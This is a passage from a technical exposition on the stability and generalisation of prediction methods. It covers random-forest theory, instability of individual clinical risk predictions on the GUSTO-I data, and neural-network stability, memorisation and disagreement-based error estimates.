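The bound ranks the three forests correctly, and Breiman proposed using it in this way, as a guide to design. It shows that very weak trees can make an accurate forest if their errors are nearly unrelated. But it gives little information about the size of the error, and it contains neither the training error nor the sample size. Strength and correlation refer to new examples, so the analyst has to estimate them from out-of-bag predictions, which also give a direct estimate of the error.

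For numerical outcomes, if each tree's average prediction equals the average outcome, the forest's true error is at most the average true error of its trees times the correlation between two trees' errors. In the one-input noise example, each tree has a true error of 2 and the correlation is 0.73, so the bound is 1.46, which is exactly the forest's true error. The correlation is high partly because the noise in a new outcome is the same for every tree.

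### Consistency and the size of the resamples

Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015), in *Consistency of random forests*, gave the first proof that forests that use Breiman's method of choosing splits approach the best possible predictions as the data accumulate. They assume that the true relationship is a sum of continuous functions, each of one input, that the inputs are uniformly distributed, and that the noise is normal. Their forests use resamples drawn without replacement instead of the bootstrap.

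Scornet and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the forest and the true relationship goes to zero if the analyst limits the number of leaves, or if the trees are fully grown but the fraction of the data in each resample shrinks faster than 1/log n. They explain that without this limit on resample size, the same training example could share a leaf with a new input in a large fraction of the trees, and its noise would never average out.

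In the noise example, if p is the share of the data in each resample, the forest's true error is 1 + p/(2 − p) and its training error is (1 − p)² times as large.

| Share of the data in each resample | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 63.2% (bootstrap) | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 0.985 | 1.005 |

With bootstrap resamples, this forest's true error stays at 1.46 however much data it has, while the best possible error is 1, so the forest is not consistent. Smaller resamples bring the true error down to 1 and close the gap between it and the training error. They have a drawback when the target does depend on the inputs, because a tree trained on 1% of the data has to predict from examples that are further away.

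For fully grown trees, Scornet and colleagues need another assumption, roughly that one or two training outcomes have a vanishing influence on which examples share a leaf. They do not know whether this holds in general, but it does if the splits ignore the outcomes, as they effectively do in the one-input example.

Consistency results also give no numbers for a real data set. With limited leaves, the result requires the number of leaves times (log a)⁹, divided by a, to go to zero, where a is the size of the resample. For a = 10,000, (log a)⁹ is about 480 million, far larger than a. The result also averages over all inputs, so a consistent forest can still predict poorly at particular inputs, especially near the edges of the data. According to *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023), Klusowski and Tian extended consistency results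 in 2022 to additive relationships in which the number of input variables grows with the sample, and Chi and colleagues went beyond additive relationships.

### Fitting the noise and still predicting well

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that forests predict well because they fit the training data so closely, although statisticians have traditionally taken a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign of poor predictions. When a tree fits its data very locally, a wrong label affects only a small region around that point. Averaging many such trees shrinks the region further, because its borders differ from tree to tree. Wyner and colleagues call the result "spiked-smooth", meaning a smooth function with narrow spikes at the noisy points.

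When the one-input forest takes a majority vote, it has spikes but no such smoothing. The nearest training example always determines 63% of the votes, so the forest makes the same predictions as a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. When the clerk records 20% of tax statuses wrongly, the forest's true error is 0.32.

A second input can change this, because trees may then disagree about which examples are close. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) illustrate this in *Why do Random Forests Work?* with two training examples. Suppose the taxed town's list contains a small old house without the tax and a large new house with it. A question about size separates them as well as a question about age. Both kinds of tree return the recorded status for the two listed houses, but they disagree about a large old house, so the forest averages the two outcomes. The forest acts like one nearest neighbour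 at the listed houses and like two where the trees disagree.

With many inputs and trees, the votes for a new house can spread over many listed houses. Suppose they spread evenly over 11, all with the same true status as the new house. The forest's true error is then 0.207, close to the best possible 0.2 and the same as for a vote among 11 nearest neighbours. But the forest's training error is 0, while the 11-neighbour rule's is 0.199, close to its true error.

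Breiman's experiments with wrong labels fit this account of forests. He randomly changed 5% of the training labels and compared the rise in test error for forests and for AdaBoost, which grows trees in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. On a breast cancer data set, the forest's error rose by 1.8% of its previous value and AdaBoost's by 43.2%. On voting records from the US Congress, the rises were 6.3% and 48.9%. These results count against the conjecture by Wyner and colleagues that AdaBoost works for the same reason as forests. However, they recommend running AdaBoost for many rounds with large trees, and Breiman's runs combined only about 50 trees.

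Curth and colleagues write each forest prediction as a weighted average of the training outcomes, and argue that the weights are more spread out at new inputs than at training inputs. The difference grows as the individual trees fit their data more closely. They use this to criticise Mentch and Zhou's explanation that forests succeed because they have few degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the sum of how strongly each training prediction depends on its own outcome, the same covariance that determines the gap for least squares. For a forest of fully grown trees on one input, this sum is about 6,300 with 10,000 examples, compared with 2 for least squares with two inputs. The degrees of freedom don't measure how widely the forest spreads its weights over the other outcomes, which is what matters at a new input.

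They also dispute the usual view that averaging trees helps only by reducing variance. They argue that averaging also evens out differences in quality between trees fitted to the same data and widens the range of functions the method can represent, since the average of several step functions can have many more steps than any one of them. They found that the gain at training inputs came mainly from reducing the effect of noise in the outcomes. At unseen inputs far from the training data, the wider range of functions mattered as well.

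### Removing an input instead of an example

All the deletions so far remove a row of the data, yet the step that distinguishes a forest from bagged trees is a random choice of columns. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, therefore measure feature instability, the average squared change in a prediction when one input is removed and the method is refitted. ("Feature" is another word for input.) Suppose that each model in an average sees a random share q of the d inputs and that predictions lie between −M and M. With infinitely many models, they prove that

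$$\text{feature instability} \le \frac{M^2}{d-1}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q},$$

whatever the base algorithm. This is the theorem of Soloff and colleagues with inputs in place of examples. For 100 inputs, q = 1/3 and M = 1, removing a typical input moves a prediction by at most about 0.07 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. With only ten inputs, the limit is 0.24.

A forest draws new features at every split, so removing a feature can change an early split and therefore all the later ones. Ma and Sun analyse a simplified forest that always splits at the midpoint of a feature's range and prefers the features it has used least. They track the sequence of splits that leads to a given new input, and in deep trees their bound on its instability grows nearly sixfold with each additional level.

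The guarantee is therefore better than the instability of a single tree only when the trees are shallow. With 100 inputs, this requires q to be below about 25% for two levels of splits, 6.5% for three levels, and 0.3% for five levels, which is less than one input out of 100. Trees in fully grown forests are usually much deeper than five levels.

In experiments on simulated and real data, they varied tree depth, resample size and the number of inputs per split, and recorded the gap between training error and test error. Feature instability helped explain the size of the gap even after they accounted for the instability from deleting examples, while random numbers used in its place did not. This is evidence of an association across forest settings, but their theorems do not bound the gap.

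Averaging over inputs also needs fewer trees to reach its theoretical limit. It takes on the order of d(1 − q)/q trees, which is 200 for 100 inputs and q = 1/3. The number needed for stability against deleting examples grows with n, so a data set of 100,000 rows and 100 columns needs about 100,000 trees with half-size resamples.

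## Risk predictions for individual patients: steady average error, unsteady individual predictions

The stability results for forests concern small changes to the data, such as the loss of one example. But a doctor using a model to choose a treatment needs to know whether it would have given this patient the same risk if another hospital had collected the data. The predicted risk would often be different, even when all the possible versions of the model are about equally accurate.

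Medical researchers have studied prediction stability closely because they build clinical prediction models, which estimate an individual patient's probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack.

### From the average risk to one person's risk

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which a model's predictions can be stable:

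1. the average predicted risk in the population
2. the whole distribution of predicted risks
3. the predictions for subgroups, such as women or an ethnic minority
4. the prediction for one individual

One simulation used a population in which half of people have the outcome. One variable determines each person's risk, and ten others are noise. The simulation drew 1,000 samples of 100 people, fitted a lasso model to each, and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 new people. For 95% of the models, the average predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58. For the roughly 30% of people at lowest risk, the average predicted risk was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

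### One heart attack patient

Researchers usually have only one sample, so Riley and Collins propose imitating new samples with the bootstrap:

1. Fit the model and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample of the same size and repeat the whole model-building process on it, including any tuning or choice of variables.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
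4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Plot each patient's new predictions against that patient's first prediction.

They call the result a prediction instability plot. If the method is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues applied this procedure to GUSTO-I, a data set of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They fitted a lasso model with eight predictors, first to all the patients and then to a random sample of 500, of whom 35 had died.

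For a patient with a first predicted risk of 0.2, models refitted with the full data gave risks between 0.15 and 0.25. With 500 patients, the range was about 0 to 0.8. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 0.1, some patients with a first prediction of 0.2 would fall below the threshold in 15–20% of refits. If the refits approximate new samples well, two hospitals that each fitted a model to 500 patients would make opposite decisions about such a patient 26–32% of the time.

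The c-statistic, the usual measure of performance, did not show this instability in individual predictions. It is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the models refitted to the small sample.

### Penalised regression and forests

Riley and Collins compared several methods on GUSTO-I. The table shows the average absolute difference between a patient's first prediction and the predictions from refitted models, and includes an example patient. The average risk of death is only 0.07, so an average change of 0.02 is substantial.

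| Method | Patients | Predictors | Average change | Example: first prediction, then approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 300 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.5, then 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | 752 | 7 real, 20 noise | 0.038 | 0.3, then 0.05 to 0.7 |
| Lasso | 752 | 7 real, 20 noise | 0.029 | 0.3, then 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Lasso | 752 | 7 | 0.019 | 0.4, then 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Forest, trees of unlimited depth | 752 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.1, then 0 to 0.5 |
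| Forest, trees three levels deep | 752 | 7 | 0.019 | much like the lasso |

The lasso's penalty helped when there were many noise variables, but the lasso still picked different variables in different resamples. With seven predictors, shrinking all the coefficients by a common factor gave an average change of 0.018, almost the same as the lasso. With all 40,830 patients, plain logistic regression had an average change of 0.0027.

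The forest with deep trees was the least stable method in the table. Tuning the forest's settings automatically made it even less stable. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to correct the shallow forest's predicted risks raised its average change from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left for growing the trees.

Part of the deep forest's instability is probably in-sample, because the procedure makes predictions for the original patients. In a fully grown forest, a patient's own outcome carries most of the weight in that patient's prediction, so nearly all the patients with a first prediction of 0.6 or more probably died. When a resample leaves out one of these patients, the new forest is grown without that patient's outcome. This would explain why the refitted predictions for these patients ranged from about 0 to 1.

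Deep forests can be unstable for new patients too. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulate a large population, fit models to many samples from it, and test every model on the same new people. One example uses samples of 456 women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Lasso models and forests had fairly stable calibration curves, which compare predicted risks with observed frequencies, but some women's predicted risks ranged from about 0 to 1 across samples. Forests with trees 15 levels deep did worse than those with trees three levels deep.

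### Losing one patient and drawing a new sample

These results are consistent with the theorems about deletions. Suppose a method predicts a patient's risk as the share of deaths among the 25 most similar patients in a sample of 500, and that all patients of this kind have a true risk of 0.2. Deleting one of the 500 at random changes the prediction by about 0.0006 on average, because the deleted patient is rarely among the 25. A new sample would contain 25 different similar patients, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.08 across samples and falls below 0.1 in about 10% of them.

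A forest's prediction is also a weighted average of training outcomes. For a forest of very many trees grown on 752 patients, the theorem of Soloff and colleagues limits the root-mean-square change from deleting one patient to about 0.024 at any given new input. By the Efron–Stein argument, 752 changes of that size could add up to any amount of variation between samples, however many trees the forest has. So forests predict stably when one patient is deleted, but their stability across separate samples also depends on how many similar patients each sample contains.

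### Why the average error hardly moves

For a patient whose true risk is p, the expected squared error of a predicted risk f is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from chance in the outcome, so no model can reduce it. For a patient with a true risk of 0.2, it is 0.16. If this patient's predictions are right on average but vary between refits with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term adds only 0.01. If one patient in ten has predictions this unstable and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.01, the second term adds only 0.0011 to the average error over all patients.

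An increase that small is hard to detect. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, developed a model on 1,231 GUSTO-I patients and tested it on 1,717 from another region. Its average squared error was 0.046. They estimated that this figure would vary with a standard deviation of 0.0016 if the model were developed again on new samples, and 0.0042 if it were tested on new sets of patients. Variation in the development sample therefore accounted for only 12% of the total variance. It accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough.

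Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, drew 100 separate training samples of 500 people from a simulated population, so their results don't depend on how well the bootstrap imitates new data. Logistic regression was correct for 73.4% of new people on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points between samples. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of each person's predictions spanned 0.26 on average. A small neural network was correct for 73.6% of new people, but the same range averaged 0.39.

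A generalisation bound limits only the average error of each refitted model, and predictions for a small group of patients hardly affect that average. Suppose that 1% of patients have a true risk of 0.5, and that one model predicts a risk of 0 for all of them while another predicts 1. If both models predict the true risk for everyone else, each has an average squared error only 0.0025 above the lowest possible.

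If two models have average squared errors within η of the lowest possible, their predictions differ by at most 2√η in the root-mean-square sense. Available generalisation bounds are far too loose for this limit to be useful. Even for a single model fixed in advance and 500 patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.055 at δ = 0.05, which is more than the average error of the GUSTO-I model. If η were 0.055, the two models' predictions could differ by as much as 0.47 in the same root-mean-square sense.

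Uniform stability does apply to every individual, but it limits only the effect of one changed record.

### How many patients are enough

The usual minimum sample sizes are meant to achieve the first two levels of stability. In Riley and Collins's simulated population, estimating the overall risk to within 0.05 requires 385 people. With samples of that size, the average error and the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual predictions varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for someone with a true risk of 0.5 varied by about 0.1 either way.

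In a large sample, the variance of a logistic regression's coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* to plan studies that aim for precise individual risks. Before collecting data, a researcher can calculate how uncertain the predicted risk will be for each kind of patient. Halving the standard error of a prediction takes about four times as many patients.

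Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, studied models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They refitted the same kind of model to 100 samples and compared the predictions for 100 real patients. The 95% range of a patient's predictions averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000, about a fivefold drop for 25 times as many patients. If surgery is recommended at a risk of 0.1 or more, an average of 6% of the models trained on 400 patients disagreed with the majority about a patient, compared with 1% of those trained on 10,000. Random forests and other tree-based methods varied more than logistic regression and improved more slowly as the samples grew.

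Barreñada and colleagues then also varied the modelling choices, including the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients, the average range was 0.39 and 11% of models disagreed with the majority, only slightly fewer than the 12% with 400 patients.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found similar disagreement between five methods fitted to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The methods ranked patients about equally well, with c-statistics from 0.81 to 0.84. The threshold for diagnosis was 0.02, but one patient's predicted risk was 0.00 from a forest, about 0.01 from two other methods, 0.03 from a fourth and 0.10 from a fifth. Some of this disagreement arose because the forest and one other method were poorly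 calibrated.

### What averaging can remove

Some of the spread is unavoidable. If a sample contains only 25 patients of a certain kind and their true risk is 0.2, any unbiased estimate based on those patients alone has a standard deviation of at least 0.08. A method can do better by also using data from other kinds of patients, but this introduces bias if their risks differ.

Averaging many refits removes some of the remaining instability. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, refitted a neural network to 200 bootstrap resamples of each of several data sets and measured how far a model's predictions lay from the median prediction of the refitted models. For an ordinary network on GUSTO-I, the average distance was 0.059. Adding a penalty for differing from the refitted models' predictions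 reduced it to 0.019, with little effect on how well the network ranked patients. The average of the 200 networks was even closer to the median, but it was harder to explain because each network used the predictors differently.

These figures probably overstate the gain, since an average of refits is bound to lie near their median. A new sample would also move that median, and the study did not measure by how much. A forest already averages refits, but the deep forest on 752 patients was still very unstable.

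Averaging can also change a decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted model gave him a risk of 0.051, but the average over bootstrap refits was 0.047.

Riley and colleagues recommend that models report the uncertainty of each prediction. A model built on 500 GUSTO-I patients predicted a risk of 0.24 for one person, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.58. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person thought that knowing the uncertainty might have led to different treatment. Critics reply that a risk already expresses uncertainty, and that an interval around it may confuse or worry patients.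 Riley and colleagues accept that doctors should not always pass the interval on to patients, but want it available to doctors and to anyone deciding whether to adopt the model.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can be worth using despite unreliable individual predictions if decisions based on it improve outcomes across the population. Riley and Collins agree that this can happen, and add that instability matters less when predictions are far from the treatment threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.1, they would treat a patient whose predictions range from 0.3 to 1 whichever version of the model they used.

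## Neural networks trained twice

Refitting a logistic regression to the same patients gives the same risks every time, but training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks because training involves chance. A network's predictions can therefore vary with both the sample and the training run.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights. It repeatedly picks a training example and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so two runs that start from different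 weights, or take the examples in a different order, usually end with different weights.

### Same predictions, different weights

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. If two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) swap positions and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, no prediction changes. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. If the weights look like random numbers with mean zero, a network's weights are typically as far from those of a copy with its hidden units shuffled as from those of an unrelated network.

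The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. A single hidden ReLU unit with input weight 1 and output weight 1 gives the same output for every input as one with weights 10 and 0.1, although the two pairs of weights are about 9 apart. Changing the second pair to 10 and 0.2 moves the weights by only 0.1 but doubles every nonzero prediction. Without further information, we can infer almost nothing about the difference between two networks' predictions from the distance between their weights.

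### Following the weights through training

The distance between the two runs' weights becomes informative if the runs share their random choices. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares two runs with the same starting weights and the same sequence of sampled indices, on training sets that differ in one example. The proof bounds the distance between the two sets of weights, then multiplies that bound by L, the most that the loss at any example can change per unit of distance. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof for ridge regression has the same two steps.

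Suppose first that the loss is convex in the weights, meaning roughly that its graph is a bowl with no separate valleys. This holds for many linear models but not for networks with hidden layers. At each step there are two possibilities:

- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. If the step is not too long, it never moves the two sets of weights further apart.
- With probability 1/n, the pick falls on the example that differs. A step of size α moves each set of weights by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.

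The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. As before, γ is the largest change in any loss when we replace one example, here averaged over the random choices in training. After T steps of sizes α₁ to α_T,

$$\gamma \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

and the expected generalisation gap is at most γ.

With 50,000 examples, L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, this limit rises by 0.02 with every pass through the data, reaching 0.2 after ten passes and 1 after fifty. For a fixed step size and number of passes, the number of examples n cancels out, so more data lowers the limit only if the steps also get shorter. With a ridge penalty of μ/2 times the sum of squared weights, the limit stays at 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts, which has the same form as the limit for exact ridge regression.

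For networks with hidden layers, a step on the same example can push the two runs' weights further apart. If the gradient changes by at most s per unit of distance between the weights, a step of size α can multiply that distance by up to 1 + αs. With s = 10 and α = 0.01, this factor is 1.1 per step, so 1,000 steps could multiply the distance by up to about 10⁴¹.

Hardt and colleagues get a usable bound by assuming that the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the replaced example first comes up, by which time the steps are shorter. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with q = cs, they prove

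$$\gamma \le \frac{1+1/q}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{1/(q+1)}\,T^{\,q/(q+1)}.$$

With 50,000 examples, L = 1, c = 1 and s = 10, the limit is 0.44 after one pass and 1.2 after three. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the limit after three passes is useless. The steps are also very short, only 0.00002 by the end of the first pass. To allow steps of 0.01 at the end of ten passes, c would have to be 5,000. The limit would then be almost exactly the number of passes, T/n = 10.

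Hardt and colleagues trained neural networks twice, with the same random choices, on data sets that differed in one randomly chosen example, and recorded the distance between the two sets of weights. The distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where their theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error, and this gap tended to rise with the weight distance. They point out that slow growth of the distance is sufficient for stability but not necessary. They left open whether training stays stable with momentum, a common technique in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) takes up that question.

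When stability is defined by comparing losses averaged over the random choices in training, training can be stable even if two runs on identical data disagree about many inputs.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that even a better proof could not make uniform stability give a useful generalisation bound for such networks. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The table shows results for training without weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) or artificially varied copies of the images.

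| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Training error, random labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 0.14 | 0 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0.48 | 0 | 0.90 |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the test error is 0.90, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and this took only slightly longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

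Uniform stability with parameter γ must hold for every training sample, including one with random labels, and it implies that the expected gap is at most γ. With random labels the gap is 0.90, so γ is at least 0.90 for each of these training procedures. The same γ applies when the labels are correct, so even the best possible uniform stability bound allows a gap of 0.90 for Inception on the true labels, where the real gap is 0.14.

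Conversely, if a training procedure had γ = 0.1, its training accuracy on random labels in ten classes could be at most about 20%, because its test accuracy would be 10%. A uniformly stable procedure therefore cannot fit random labels. A strong enough penalty prevents a network from fitting them, and AlexNet with weight decay did fail to do so. But Inception and the fully connected networks fitted them even with weight decay, and Inception's test accuracy on the true labels was about the same with or without it.

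The argument also applies to bounds that count the rules a network could represent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception has. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states the conclusion as an observation that the learning algorithm "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

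The argument does not apply to bounds that take the labels into account. Zhang and colleagues say that the weakest notion of stability depends on the data and is equivalent to a small gap, but that researchers have found it hard to use. The equation in the section on ridge regression shows why. The expected gap equals the amount by which the loss on an example falls when that example enters the sample. For Inception trained on the true labels, this amount is 0.14, which we know only from measuring the test error.

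### Memorised examples

The drop in loss when an example enters the sample need not be the same for every example. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by Vitaly Feldman, defines a score for each training example. With $f$ and $f_{-i}$ as before, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}_i = P\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big) - P\big(f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i\big),$$

where the probabilities are over the random choices in training. A score of 1 means that the network always gets the example right if it has seen it and never otherwise. This is in-sample instability, measured one example at a time. Averaged over the sample, the score equals the leave-one-out error minus the training error. A network that fits its training data perfectly and has a test error of 0.25 must therefore have an average score of about 0.25.

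Feldman argues that accurate learning may require such scores. Suppose a list of 1,000 houses includes one houseboat, unlike anything else on the list, and the clerk records 20% of tax statuses wrongly. An algorithm that copies the houseboat's record will be right about the true status of other houseboats 80% of the time, while one that ignores it can only guess. If a tenth of new cases belong to types with a single record each, ignoring those records raises the error by 3 percentage points. But the algorithm cannot tell which single records are wrong, so it has to copy the wrong ones too.

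Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real images. Estimating the scores directly would have required millions of training runs, so they trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. For each image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. Out-of-bag predictions in random forests similarly use the trees that did not see a given example. About 18,100 images, or 36%, had scores above 0.25. Many of these were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

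Feldman and Zhang also measured each training image's influence on each test image, which is how much training on the first raises the chance of classifying the second correctly. CIFAR-100 has 5 million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. Only 1,015 of these pairs had an influence of at least 0.15 and a training image with a memorisation score of at least 0.25. So these networks had high out-of-sample stability and low in-sample stability, like nearest neighbours and forests.

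The few strong influences matter for accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the 1,015 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in those pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Of these test images, 774 depended strongly on only one training image. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

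The ImageNet comparison gives only modest support for the theory, since most of the 3.4 points came from having less data. The CIFAR-100 result is stronger, but the highest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which result from how people collected the images. More than 80% of the selected pairs had influences below 0.4, and these usually showed similar but separate scenes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical data sets, and that memorising can reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorised examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

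### How often two networks disagree

Memorisation scores describe the effect of one example. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) measured how much predictions vary between whole training runs. They trained pairs of networks and counted the test images on which the two networks' predictions differed. The networks in each pair differed in their training data, their starting weights, the order of their examples, or both their data and starting weights. The table shows averages for a standard image network (ResNet18) trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

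| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |

If two networks each have a test error of 0.34, their disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.68. In every row it is close to the test error. The 2020 paper on distributional generalisation had already reported this for networks trained on separate samples. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement nearly equals test error even when both networks are trained on the same data, and that it follows small changes in test error as the network's width, depth and other settings vary. One can therefore estimate test error by training a network twice and counting disagreements on unlabelled images.

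The table also lets us split the variation between networks into a part due to the sample and a part due to the training run. If we represent each prediction by a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, the probability that two independent networks disagree equals the total variance of these numbers. This probability is 0.348 when the data and the starting weights both differ, and 0.307 when only the starting weights differ, so the sample accounts for about 12% of the variance and the training run for the rest. The 12% corresponds to ρ in the forest formula, the correlation between two members trained on the same data. Averaging the votes of many networks trained on one sample would therefore remove most of the variation between teams with separate samples. It would remove a larger share than for Bühlmann and Yu's threshold rule, where ρ is a third. The 12% estimate is rough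 because it comes from a small difference between two averages.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. Across many trained networks, the shares voting for each class are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images on which 80% of the networks vote "cat" are cats. Suppose there are only two classes, and a share q of the networks votes for the first class on each image in a group. Two random networks disagree on one of these images with probability 2q(1 − q). If the shares are calibrated, a share q of the images belongs to the first class. A random network then votes for the second class on an image of the first with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so its error probability is also 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.8, both are 0.32, as they were for the nearest-neighbour rule with the clerk's 20% errors.

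If the shares are not perfectly calibrated, the average disagreement differs from the average test error by at most the calibration error in the last column. The actual differences were about a third of that limit or less.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and with labels one could measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in a caveat they added after reading a draft of the objection. Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem has a very short proof. The disagreement rate is the error rate one would expect if the vote shares were the true class probabilities, so it matches the real error whenever the shares are right on average. Without calibration, the two rates can differ widely. For example, with two classes,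 if 70% of some group of images belong to class A but only 20% of the networks vote for A on each of them, the networks disagree 32% of the time and are wrong 62% of the time.

The objection matters most for unlabelled data from a new source, where people would most like to use the method. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on a related collection that includes images from another source. In both cases calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on the related collection. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet and on a set of pictures in four styles. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and they concluded that the regularity is real but that the calibration measures do not explain it. Jiang and colleagues also found mixed results under a change of source. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the match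 roughly held for most combinations of the four picture styles, but it failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

### Whether a tight bound can exist

Disagreement estimates the test error under a condition that the analyst cannot check without labels. A generalisation bound should need no such condition, but the bounds in use for neural networks are mostly too loose to be informative. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) showed that when a model class is large compared with the sample, any bound that ignores which algorithm produced the model must be loose for many combinations of algorithm and data source. Even a bound for one particular algorithm cannot be tight for every source if the algorithm learns well enough.

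In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask when a tight bound is possible for a given algorithm and a given collection of data sources. A bound is tight if, for most sources and samples, it lies only slightly above the true error. Such a bound is possible only if the true error can be estimated accurately from the training sample.

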